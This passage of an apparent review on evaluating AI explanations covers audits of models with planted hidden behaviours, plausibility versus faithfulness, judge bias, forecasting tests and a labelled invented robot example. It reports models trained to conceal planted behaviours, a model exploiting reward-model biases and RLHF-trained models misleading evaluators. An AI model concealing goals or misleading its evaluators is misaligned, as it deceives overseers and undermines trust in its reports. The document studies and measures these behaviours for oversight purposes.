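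More recent work uses AI agents to do the search. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secretly favouring a particular country, and each trained not to disclose it. An investigating agent questions each model without being told what to look for. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave this agent a new tool, a small set of added weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. This adapter was trained across hundreds of other models with planted behaviours. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

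The agent makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any one of them is right. The 14 behaviours are ones that safety researchers already worry about, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, so a baseline that made ten guesses from prior knowledge alone might well find some of them. The comparison between tools is more reliable, since the agent has the same general knowledge whichever tool it uses.

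### From planted reasons to natural ones

Planted reasons are usually simpler and stronger than natural ones. Plunkett and colleagues used a weighted sum of five attributes, and Adebayo and colleagues kept only cues that could change more than 85% of predictions. A real classifier might use a hospital tag only when the rest of the X-ray is unclear. The usual thresholds would exclude such a model from the experiment, even though its fault would be harder to find and could still harm patients.

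How the experimenter plants a reason also affects the result. Sheshadri and colleagues found it easier to detect behaviours planted through synthetic documents than the same kinds of behaviour planted through demonstrations. Atkinson and colleagues found that a mid-sized Qwen3 model reported its preferences much better when they trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers than when they trained all of them. Results may therefore be poor because the planting put the reason somewhere unusual in the model, or good only because it put the reason somewhere convenient.

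Shenoy and colleagues tested how well their adapter works when a behaviour is not a recent addition. Models described two planted behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviours were added after the adapter was trained, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already in the base model. In another test, they used a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a system that scores outputs during training. With the adapter, the model disclosed 16 of 52 such behaviours but never stated the aim that connected them.

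Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied more natural cases in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026). They collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes, and measured whether each had become safer or riskier in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. They then trained adapters to make the models report these changes, most of which may have been unintended. The table gives the average of several accuracy measures, out of 100.

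| Method | New models, familiar categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Standard adapter | 51.9 | 35.3 |
| Adapter designed by Yoshida and colleagues | 52.1 | 41.3 |

When both the models and the categories were new, the standard adapter did barely better than always giving the most common answer. The new adapter design did better, but it was still wrong about many models. These adapters learned from unplanned changes, so the results suggest that such changes are hard to report even with suitable training. The results do not measure how well training on planted behaviours transfers.

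Failing a test with planted reasons is usually more informative than passing one. A method that misses a strong, simple cause that the model clearly uses is unlikely to find a weak or complex one, unless the reason was planted in an unusual way. An evaluator can learn more from a pass by planting the same reason with more than one training method and at several strengths, for example so that it changes 20%, 50% or 90% of decisions. The weakest version that the explanations still reveal gives a rough idea of what they would miss in a real system.

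## Choosing the judges and the questions

Tests with planted reasons show what an explanation method can find in a model built for the test. On real systems, most evaluations still end with someone judging whether the explanations are good. That judgment can restart the confirmation loop, depending on who the judges are and what they are asked to do.

### The case against plausibility

Jin and colleagues (2023) argue that developers of explainable AI (XAI) should stop choosing or training explanation methods by plausibility, meaning how convincing people find the explanations (*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*). The practice is common. They cite a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020, in which 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation measured plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

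Their main objection applies even if the explanations are reasonably faithful. People use explanations partly to decide whether to accept an answer, and a convincing explanation of a wrong answer makes the mistake harder to catch. Suppose a person either accepts an AI system's answer or uses their own. Let A be the system's accuracy, H the person's accuracy and p the probability that the person accepts. If explanations are equally convincing whether the system is right or wrong, p is the same in both cases, and

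team accuracy = pA + (1 − p)H

This is a weighted average of A and H, so the team can never do better than its better member. Now suppose the person accepts right answers with probability c and wrong ones with probability w. If the person's own accuracy does not depend on whether the system is right,

team accuracy = cA + [(1 − c)A + (1 − w)(1 − A)]H

Suppose a system is 80% accurate and the person using it is 70% accurate. If the person accepts 90% of the system's answers, whether they are right or wrong, and answers the rest themselves, the team scores 79%, slightly worse than the system alone. If the person accepts 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones, the team scores 87.4%. All of the improvement comes from explanations that are less convincing when the system is wrong. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues found no statistical difference in the plausibility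 of explanations between correct and incorrect predictions.

Jin and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from MRI scans. The surgeons gave a first grade, saw an AI model's grade with a heat map, and then gave a final grade. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely the heat map matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 in the 649 decisions where the surgeon's final grade agreed with the model's and 3.82 in the 95 where it didn't. Jin and colleagues conclude that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept the model's answer, and they found the same after adjusting for how difficult each scan was. But agreement could also have raised the ratings, because a surgeon who had already reached the model's grade had probably looked at the same part of the scan, and so would have rated the heat map highly.

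In another analysis, they compared 16 explanation methods on a tumour-grading task. The methods with the highest average plausibility also gave the most convincing explanations of wrong predictions. This is almost true by definition, because all 16 methods explained the same predictions, and a method that is more convincing overall will usually be more convincing about the mistakes too. It is still a fair warning to anyone who picks a method from a plausibility ranking.

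### The case for plausibility

A faithful explanation is no use if nobody can follow it. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) argues that people understand an AI system more easily, and delegate to it more willingly, when it reasons as they do. Unfamiliar reasoning takes more effort to follow because readers have to set aside their own view of the problem. The paper cites a study in which dermatologists trusted a melanoma system more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. Both sides of the debate can accept that result, but the trust was deserved only if the overlap was greater when the system was right.

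Jin and colleagues reply that an explanation can be clear without being plausible. In their example, a classifier tells bees from flies, and a heat map of its decision highlights a flower. The map is puzzling alone, but a caption naming the flower as the important feature makes it clear how the classifier decided and that it has learned the wrong thing. This explanation would still lose points if it were scored on plausibility.

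Plausibility is easier to defend as a way of spotting errors. If a heat map for a tumour scan highlights the edge of the skull, a doctor has a reason to look again. Jin and colleagues accept this use if someone first measures how strongly plausibility correlates with the model's correctness. In their earlier tests on brain scans, the correlation was about 0.3 to 0.4, so an implausible heat map was only weak evidence of an error.

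The warning is probably more reliable when the explanation is faithful, as Ying and colleagues' results suggested, but training for plausibility does not guarantee faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared several ways of using human guidance to train image models on data with a deliberate shortcut. Two of them improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness, which the researchers measured by altering the input. A third could make the models rely less on the shortcut while making their explanations less faithful.

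### Explanations that match what people already believe

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to information that supports one's existing beliefs. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured it in 153 experts from the German real-estate industry. They first stated how much they thought three features changed an apartment's price per square metre: its city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether it had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted Green. The experts then estimated prices for eight apartments, with one group working unaided, another seeing an AI system's predictions, and a third also seeing explanations that gave each feature's contribution in euros. Afterwards, everyone stated their beliefs again.

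Experts who saw explanations changed their beliefs by 299 euros on average, compared with about 165 euros in the other two groups. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if it agreed with the expert about whether a feature raised or lowered the price, which happened about half the time. The table shows how closely final beliefs followed the explanations. A value of 0.30 means that, for experts with the same initial belief, an extra 100 euros in the explanation went with an extra 30 euros in the final belief.

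| Expert's confidence in the initial belief | Conflicting explanation | Confirming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Explanations that confirmed the experts' beliefs had about the same influence at every level of confidence, while confident experts largely ignored explanations that conflicted with their beliefs. (The difference in the low-confidence row is not statistically significant.) Bauer and colleagues treat this as a departure from Bayes' rule, which is debatable, because an expert who is unsure how reliable a tool is can reasonably trust it less when it contradicts something the expert knows well. Whether or not the experts were biased, their responses to explanations depended on their prior beliefs, which is a problem for anyone who uses such responses to measure faithfulness.

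An accompanying experiment with 607 laypeople shows that explanations that confirm people's beliefs can lead to worse decisions. Participants decided whether to invest money with borrowers described by ten characteristics. Many already suspected that very competitive people would not repay, and the explanations supported this. When the system predicted that the most competitive borrowers would repay, participants who saw explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for participants who saw only predictions. Across all borrowers, participants who saw explanations made the right decision 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only predictions. Participants had also put most weight on agreeableness, which the explanations showed to be nearly irrelevant. They relied on it less while the explanations were on screen, but returned to it once the explanations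 were removed.

Explanations can also change what the judges believe. At the end of the first experiment, the experts priced an apartment in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. For a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne estimated 3,140 euros on average, while those who had worked unaided estimated 4,752. People who have used a system for months may therefore approve of its explanations because they learned their beliefs from it. An evaluator should ask how long each judge has worked with the system.

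In *What's the Difference?* (2026), participants diagnosed a medical problem themselves before an AI system confirmed or contradicted them. Their confidence rose after confirmation and barely fell after contradiction. Many also switched to the system's diagnosis when it contradicted them, a sign of automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine). The experiment varied whether the recommendation matched participants' beliefs, so it does not isolate the effect of an explanation that matches them.

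Some experiments have found no such effect. Sun found no difference between people who knew something about a claim and people who did not, either in how they judged an AI system's explanations or in how often they agreed with the system. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) gave people two explanations, one about content and one about social information, that sometimes conflicted. It found no strong evidence that conflicting pairs reinforced confirmation bias beyond people's general habit of keeping their first answer. Neither result directly contradicts Bauer and colleagues, because knowing about a claim is different from having a firm opinion on it, and a conflicting pair gives everyone something to agree with.

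Judges may also approve of explanations they have hardly read. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) often spent very little time on explanations, especially when the system suggested what they already thought was right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people chains of reasoning with deliberate errors. Participants tended to trust the reasoning more when they agreed with the verdict (a correlation of 0.82) and less when they detected more errors (−0.45). Missing steps misled participants most often. They overlooked the error and still relied heavily on the output in 27.5% of trials with a missing step, compared with 14.5% of trials with a contradiction. Perhaps readers supply the missing step from their own knowledge, which makes the explanation seem complete.

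### Asking for forecasts

An evaluator can instead ask judges to use the explanation to predict what the system will do on a new input, then check their predictions against what it actually does. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how much an explanation helps with such predictions.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who relies on the explanation will expect the model to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The penguin question is a good test because readers would predict no from their own knowledge but yes from the explanation.

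*The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the two scores used in this approach. Precision measures how well people's forecasts match the model's outputs, and generality measures how varied the new inputs are. Both matter, because an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question can be precise without being informative. Chen and colleagues found that explanations from models including GPT-4 had low precision, and that precision did not correlate with plausibility. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so newer models' explanations may well be more precise. The lack of correlation is more important, because it means that choosing the explanations people found plausible would not have produced more precise ones.

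Forecasting also works for agents that act in games. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) had 120 people watch agents play the strategy game StarCraft II, read explanations and predict the agents' actions. Explanations that followed chains of cause and effect, such as building supply depots to destroy more enemy units later, led to better predictions than the two alternatives. Their effect on trust was not statistically significant, so measuring only trust would have shown no clear difference.

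Accurate forecasts still don't prove that an explanation describes the agent's reasoning. Madumal and colleagues drew the diagram of causes by hand and fitted its equations to data from the agent's play. A person could predict a competent player's moves with such a diagram because it describes the game well. The evaluator therefore needs the same baselines as before, including forecasts by people who have watched the agent but read no explanations. A faithful explanation can also fail this forecasting test if it is too long or technical for the judges to use.

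Forecasts can expose a problem with shaping rewards, too. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate predictor for each source of reward c, alongside the agent:

U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward from source c alone, and U estimates how strongly that source affects the agent's prospects if it takes action a in state s. For example, if a robot goes down when the user expected it to go up, the explanation might be that the upper route passes close to some stairs. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's actions more accurately than people who read other standard types, and rated the explanations more understandable and useful.

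The agent doesn't use these predictors to choose its actions. If one of them tracked the potential-based shaping reward for the delivery robot's marked lane, it could indicate that the lane has a strong influence, even though that reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Someone who used that explanation to predict the robot's behavior would expect it to go out of its way to reach the lane, and would then see that it didn't.

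### Explanations that give the answer away

If the judge forecasts the same decision that the explanation is about, the explanation may simply reveal it. "The reviewer hated the film" tells a reader that the classifier chose "negative", but not how it reached that answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, devised a correction. They used a second model as the judge and had it forecast the first model's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. An explanation leaks if the judge can forecast correctly from the explanation alone. The researchers calculated

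gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

separately for explanations that leak and explanations that do not, then averaged the two gains with equal weight.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. Those 80 raise the judge's accuracy from 70% to 98%, a gain of 28 points. With the other 20, accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. The ordinary average gain is 21.4 points, while the adjusted gain is 11.5. Reporting the two groups separately is more informative than either figure, because it shows that these explanations helped only when they gave the answer away.

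Forecasts about new inputs avoid most of this problem, since an explanation written for one question does not usually contain the answer to another. Some of the problem remains if the new input is so similar to the original that the judge can safely repeat the old answer.

### Test cases where the human prior is wrong

People can also forecast well by ignoring the explanation and guessing that the system will do the sensible thing. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested how much this matters. They used two models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. One was right about 75% of the time. They had trained the other to follow an odd rule, selecting the first appearance in the passage of the question's last word, and it was right about 15% of the time.

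In the study, 123 crowd workers predicted which words a model would select. Some saw the passage with no highlights, and others saw the most influential words highlighted by one of two standard methods, gradients or integrated gradients. After each prediction they saw the model's real answer, so they could learn how it behaved. The table shows how often their predictions matched the model's answers.

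| Explanation | Sensible model | Model with the odd rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

Someone who tested only the sensible model would have recommended integrated gradients. On the model with the odd rule, where common sense was no help, gradients did better. Workers who saw no highlights never worked out the rule. They answered the question correctly 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer.

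The highlighted words may include the answer, so part of the gain over no highlights could come from revealing it. The comparison between the two methods is fairer because both highlight a similar number of words. Their ranking did not reverse when González and colleagues kept the sensible model and added distracting sentences to the passages, though the gap was small (52% for integrated gradients against 49% for the other method).

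The mix of test cases determines how much an evaluator can learn. If the system departs from common belief in 10% of cases, a judge who ignores the explanation and predicts from common belief will be right 90% of the time, which leaves little room for even a perfect explanation to help. If it departs in 50% of cases, the same judge will be right only half the time. If it departed in every case, judges would soon learn to predict the opposite of what they expected, without needing the explanation.

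To select cases, the evaluator can ask outsiders what they expect the system to do on a large set of inputs, run the system, and choose equal numbers of cases where its behaviour did and did not match their expectations. This oversamples unusual behaviour, so the evaluator should report results for the two groups separately and not present their average as the accuracy to expect in normal use.

### Training on ratings

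Training a system towards its judges' taste makes their approval weaker evidence that its explanations are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect for answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The researchers gave evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

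These errors are about whether an answer is right, and judges might make more or fewer errors about whether an explanation is faithful. To find out, an evaluator can record how often judges accept explanations known to be unfaithful, such as those from models with planted reasons, before and after the system is trained on ratings.

Evaluators can also make errors easier to see. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of answers judged correct that are wrong. Explanations in favour of the answer produced a very high rate of false trust, and explanations that gave points for and against it produced the lowest. The measure also depends on how often the system is wrong, so a fair comparison of formats must use the same answers.

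In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with 192 people and questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. All participants discussed the question with the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Two-sided arguments therefore seem to help judges catch mistakes but make them less accurate when the model is right, and giving judges a search engine is not enough to stop them trusting wrong answers.

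### Language models as judges

Language models can judge thousands of explanations cheaply, but they learn from much the same human writing as the models they judge, so they may share those models' human priors and mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that model judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for differences in ability.

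To measure similarity, it is not enough to count how often two models agree, because two accurate models will agree often just by being right. The usual correction is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Goel and colleagues use a refined version that also accounts for the probability each model gives to every possible answer.

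They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable, so a judge from a different company may not be independent. An evaluator can calculate how similar each candidate judge is to the system, prefer one with low similarity, and test it on explanations already known to be unfaithful. The test matters most, because a judge can make different mistakes from the system and still share the human prior in question.

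### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (*PNAS*, 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for concepts that might be new to people. They searched the network's activations for directions that distinguished its choice of plan in some positions. They kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that another network could learn it from examples, and new, meaning that it fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

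Four leading grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and finally chose moves in positions they had not seen. All four did better in the last stage than in the first.

A grandmaster's opinion of a concept could not raise this score. The players' moves in new positions would improve only if they had learned something about AlphaZero's play from the concept, whether it seemed elegant or strange. The novelty filter also made it harder for the players to succeed with what they already knew. But the study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions in the last stage. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of practice.

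Improvement also shows only that the examples taught the players something useful. They may have learned a simpler pattern that leads to the same moves as the concept the researchers found. An evaluator could test for this by including positions where the two lead to different moves.

### Blinding, independent judges and fixed criteria

Judges should be blinded to information that could sway them. They should not know which explanations came from the system and which from a prior-only baseline, and they should make a forecast before seeing the system's answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) shows why the order matters. Participants knew a relevant fact and had been told that the AI system lacked it. Showing them the system's reasoning still raised their agreement with it from 77.3% to 81.3%, or to 81.7% with longer reasoning.

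Blinding adds work and makes the test less realistic. Adding one baseline explanation for every system explanation doubles the number of judgements. People usually see the system's answer in normal use, so an evaluator who wants to know how they will behave in practice needs a second, unblinded test. Even with blinding, as Recchia and colleagues point out, a judge may have a good idea of what the system's answer is.

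Judges should not be people who supplied the human prior, which rules out the annotators, the reward designers and anyone who rated the system's outputs in training. It is also better to avoid long-standing users. Outsiders are affordable for everyday tasks. González and colleagues paid each participant $5.25 for about 20 minutes' work, or roughly $650 for all 123 before any platform fees. Brain scans require specialists, who are scarce, expensive and often trained on the same textbooks as the annotators. When nearly everyone holds a belief, such as that drivers brake for pedestrians, no human judge is independent of it. Money is then better spent on finding cases where the belief leads people to mispredict the system's behaviour than on finding more judges.

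Before collecting any results, the evaluator should write down the test cases, the baseline, the passing score and the behaviour that would count against the explanation. Otherwise the evaluator will tend to excuse a familiar explanation's wrong forecasts as unusual cases, but fail an unfamiliar explanation with the same record. The drawback is that the passing score may turn out to be badly chosen, and changing it fairly then requires new cases. A small pilot makes a bad choice less likely, but it uses up some of the cases where the human prior is wrong, which are the hardest to find.

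## A complete evaluation worked through with numbers

This example and its numbers are invented, except for figures from named studies. A company runs a delivery robot in an office building. Operators first drove it by remote control, slowing down whenever someone was near, and the robot learned to copy them. Engineers then trained it further with a shaping reward that subtracted one point for every second it spent within two metres of a person. Each time the robot slows down, a separate program reads the robot's network activations and writes a one-sentence explanation. Out of 1,000 explanations, one for each slowdown, 820 cite a person nearby. Staff check the explanations and approve 85% of them, and the company trusts any explanation they approve.

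The company now wants to use the robot in a crowded lobby, so it needs to know whether the robot slows down for people. In the corridors where the operators drove, people usually waited for the lift behind a yellow line on the floor, so the robot may have learned to slow down at yellow lines instead. Such a robot would have copied the operators fairly well, but it would be dangerous in a lobby without lines.

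### The order of the tests

The evaluator runs the cheapest tests first and stops as soon as a result settles the decision.

| Step | Rough cost | Result in this case | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the human priors | A day | Operators, reward designers and staff all believe the robot should slow for people | The program that writes the explanations gets no information from the robot's network |
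| Compare with a prior-only baseline and a null model | A few days | Staff approve 83% of explanations by outsiders who saw only the video; for a network with random weights, the program cites people 30% of the time | The program cites people as often for the random network as for the real one |
| Change the named cause in a simulator | A week | Of 200 explanations that cite a person, 80 are faithful, 90 are unfaithful and 30 are unclear | At least 95% are faithful, or at most 5% |
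| Plant known reasons in copies of the robot | Two weeks | The program cites people for 95% of slowdowns in a copy that responds to people, and for 55% in a copy that responds to lines | The program cites people equally often for both copies |
| Run the two-by-two test of the judges | Two weeks | See below | The result shows whether the company can rely on approvals |
| Retrain without the human prior | Two months | Not needed | |

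The first two steps don't settle whether the explanations are true. A penalty for being near people is not potential-based, so it may have changed what the robot does, and the explanations could be true. But outsiders' guesses are approved almost as often as the program's explanations, so we can't tell from the 85% approval rate whether the explanations are true.

In the third step, the evaluator replays 200 slowdowns with the person removed, with the yellow line removed, and with both removed. In 80 cases, the robot doesn't slow down without the person, so the explanation counts as faithful. In 90, the robot still slows down without the person but not without the line, so the explanation counts as unfaithful. In the other 30, either the person or the line is enough to slow the robot, and the evaluator sets these cases aside.

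That is reason enough to keep the robot out of the lobby. The fifth step uses the two copies of the robot from the fourth step to test whether the company's staff can pick out the good explanations in daily use.

Retraining comes last because it costs the most. The company can skip this step because it only needs to know what the robot responds to, not which part of its training was responsible. Engineers trying to repair the robot would need to know both.

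### Crossing faithfulness with familiarity

The two-by-two design varies two things separately: whether an explanation is faithful, and whether it matches the human prior used in training.

Psychologists have used the same design for decades to study belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard in which people judged whether short arguments were logically valid. Validity was determined by logic, independently of what the participants thought. People accepted 92% of both the valid and the invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but 46% of the valid and 8% of the invalid ones when it was unbelievable.

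For the robot, the two copies take the place of logic in determining which explanations are faithful. Engineers trained one copy to slow down only for people and the other only at yellow lines, then confirmed this with replays. The evaluator collects 20 scenes in which a robot slows down near both a person and a line, and writes the explanations "It slowed down because of the person" and "It slowed down because of the yellow line". Each is faithful for one copy and unfaithful for the other, so the same words appear in both the faithful and unfaithful cells. The judges' opinions don't affect which explanations count as faithful.

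The judges are 20 of the staff who normally check explanations. They share the operators' belief, which would rule them out of most tests, but this test measures how reliable their approvals are. After some practice, each judge watches every scene once, along with two other clips of the same copy, and says whether the explanation gives the real reason. The extra clips sometimes show a person without a line or a line without a person, so an attentive judge can learn which one matters. The evaluator rotates the scenes so that each judge sees five in each cell, which gives 100 judgements per cell.

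| Approvals out of 100 | Matches the prior (person) | Contradicts the prior (line) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90 | 45 | 67.5 |
| Unfaithful | 80 | 15 | 47.5 |
| Average | 85 | 30 | |
| Faithful ÷ unfaithful | 1.13 | 3 | |

Being faithful adds 20 points to an explanation's approval rate on average, and matching the prior adds 55. An unfaithful explanation that cites a person is approved 80% of the time, compared with 45% for a faithful one that cites a line. The ratios in the last row are the likelihood ratios from Bayes' rule. Based on these ratios, approval is fairly good evidence of faithfulness when an explanation contradicts the prior and very weak evidence when it matches.

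### Sensitivity and threshold

Judges might approve too many familiar explanations either because they are worse at telling which of them are faithful or because they hold these explanations to a lower standard. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates the two. It assumes that a judge finds each explanation more or less convincing and approves those that pass a threshold. Faithful explanations are more convincing on average, but some unfaithful ones are more convincing than some faithful ones.

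Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. It is zero if the judge cannot tell them apart. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, so a negative value means that the judge approves readily. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

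c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2

Here h is the share of faithful explanations that judges approve, and f is the share of unfaithful explanations they approve. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. In Excel it is NORMSINV.

| | Matches the prior | Contradicts the prior |
|---|---|---|
| z(h) | 1.28 | −0.13 |
| z(f) | 0.84 | −1.04 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.44 | 0.91 |
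| Threshold c | −1.06 | 0.58 |

For explanations that match the prior, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations lower and sensitivity is about half as high. (If judges approve all or none of a group, z is infinite. One common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of judgements in both groups.) A lower threshold may mean that the judges consciously relax their standards or that every explanation citing a person feels more convincing, but these data can't distinguish the two.

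The formulas also assume that the impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that graded ratings can be used to test this assumption but yes-or-no answers can't, which is a reason to ask judges how sure they are.

Faithfulness raises approval by 30 points when the explanation contradicts the prior and by only 10 when it matches. This difference doesn't prove that familiarity makes judges less able to tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, because the same sensitivity can produce gaps of different sizes. A judge with a d′ of 0.9 and a neutral threshold approves 67% of faithful explanations and 33% of unfaithful ones, a gap of about 35 points. If the judge becomes more lenient with the same d′, the rates might be 95% and 77%, a gap of only 18 points.

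When Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, they found almost the same sensitivity for believable and unbelievable conclusions (0.62 and 0.67). Belief had mainly moved the threshold, although psychologists had for years taken gaps like those in the 1983 experiment as evidence that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions. An average over all judges can hide differences between them, however. In one large study, people who had solved at least one of three trick problems were more sensitive when the conclusion was unbelievable (1.38 against 0.91), while those who had solved none showed little difference.

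The remedy depends on whether the problem is the threshold or sensitivity. The company could tell its staff to approve an explanation that cites a person only if they are very sure. If they then approved 45% of faithful ones instead of 90%, and sensitivity stayed at 0.44, they would approve about 29% of unfaithful ones. The likelihood ratio would rise from 1.13 to about 1.6, still well below 3. To do better, the staff would need more evidence, such as clips chosen to show people and lines separately.

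Language models used as judges also lower their threshold for accepting an answer when it comes with a justification. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models decide whether answers to questions about images were correct. Adding a plain justification reduced the share of wrong answers the judges rejected by 12.7 percentage points and the share of right answers they rejected by 10.7 points. The average threshold fell by 0.39, with no clear change in sensitivity. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the extra right answers accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones. Generic text that gave no support for the answer did not lower the threshold, so the content of the justifications probably mattered. The judges assessed answers, not the faithfulness of explanations, but the study shows why an evaluator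 should report the two error rates separately.

### How many judgements and how many judges

Among the robot explanations that match the prior, the gap between 90% and 80% is uncertain. If every judgement is independent, its 95% interval is

0.90 − 0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/100) = 0.10 ± 0.098

or roughly 0 to 20 points. The judges might have almost no ability to spot an unfaithful explanation that cites a person, or a modest one. With 400 judgements per cell, the interval would be about 5 to 15 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 7 to 13.

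The same calculation gives the threshold shift of 1.64 an interval of about 1.4 to 1.9, so the shift is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in sensitivity, 0.47, has an interval of about −0.1 to 1.1, which includes zero, so it could be due to chance. An evaluator who looked only at percentage points would have been more confident of a difference, because the 20-point difference between the gaps of 30 and 10 points has an interval of about 4 to 36, which excludes zero.

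But the judgements are not independent, because each judge makes 20 of them. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain the problem with an imaginary test of two cat foods. Over 28 days, seven cats eat 56 meals between them, and they eat more of the second food. A simple test that treats the meals as independent gives a fairly encouraging p-value of 0.09. But some cats eat more than others, and some prefer one of the recipes, so the 56 meals are weaker evidence about cats in general than the test suggests.

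In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three people rate how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The usual analysis found very strong evidence of differences between the models (p < 10⁻¹⁶). When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample of all possible raters, the differences were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.76). They calculated that reliable scores would require 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

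Suppose the robot's judges differ in their ability to spot unfaithful explanations that cite a person, so that the gap between the two approval rates varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 15 points. With J judges and n judgements per cell, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.15²/J)

| Judges | Judgements per cell by each judge | Total per cell | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
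| 20 | 5 | 100 | ±12 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | ±8 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | ±6 points |

The margin can't fall below about 6.6 points however many judgements the 20 judges make, so recruiting more judges is a better use of money. But if a company's 20 judges are the only people who will ever check explanations, their differences from other people don't matter, and the simpler calculation is more accurate.

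A mixed-effects model handles this variation. It estimates the average effects together with how much they vary between judges and between scenes:

z(P(approve)) = b₀ + b₁ × faithful + b₂ × matching + b₃ × faithful × matching + judge's deviations + scene's deviations

If "faithful" and "matching" are each coded as ½ for yes and −½ for no, the totals above give an average sensitivity (b₁) of 0.68, a threshold shift (b₂) of 1.64 and a difference in sensitivity (b₃) of −0.47. Trippas and colleagues recommend a model of this kind as the standard for belief-bias experiments. They also show that pooling can distort the results. Two judges who each have a sensitivity of 1 but very different thresholds appear to have a sensitivity of 0.76 when pooled.

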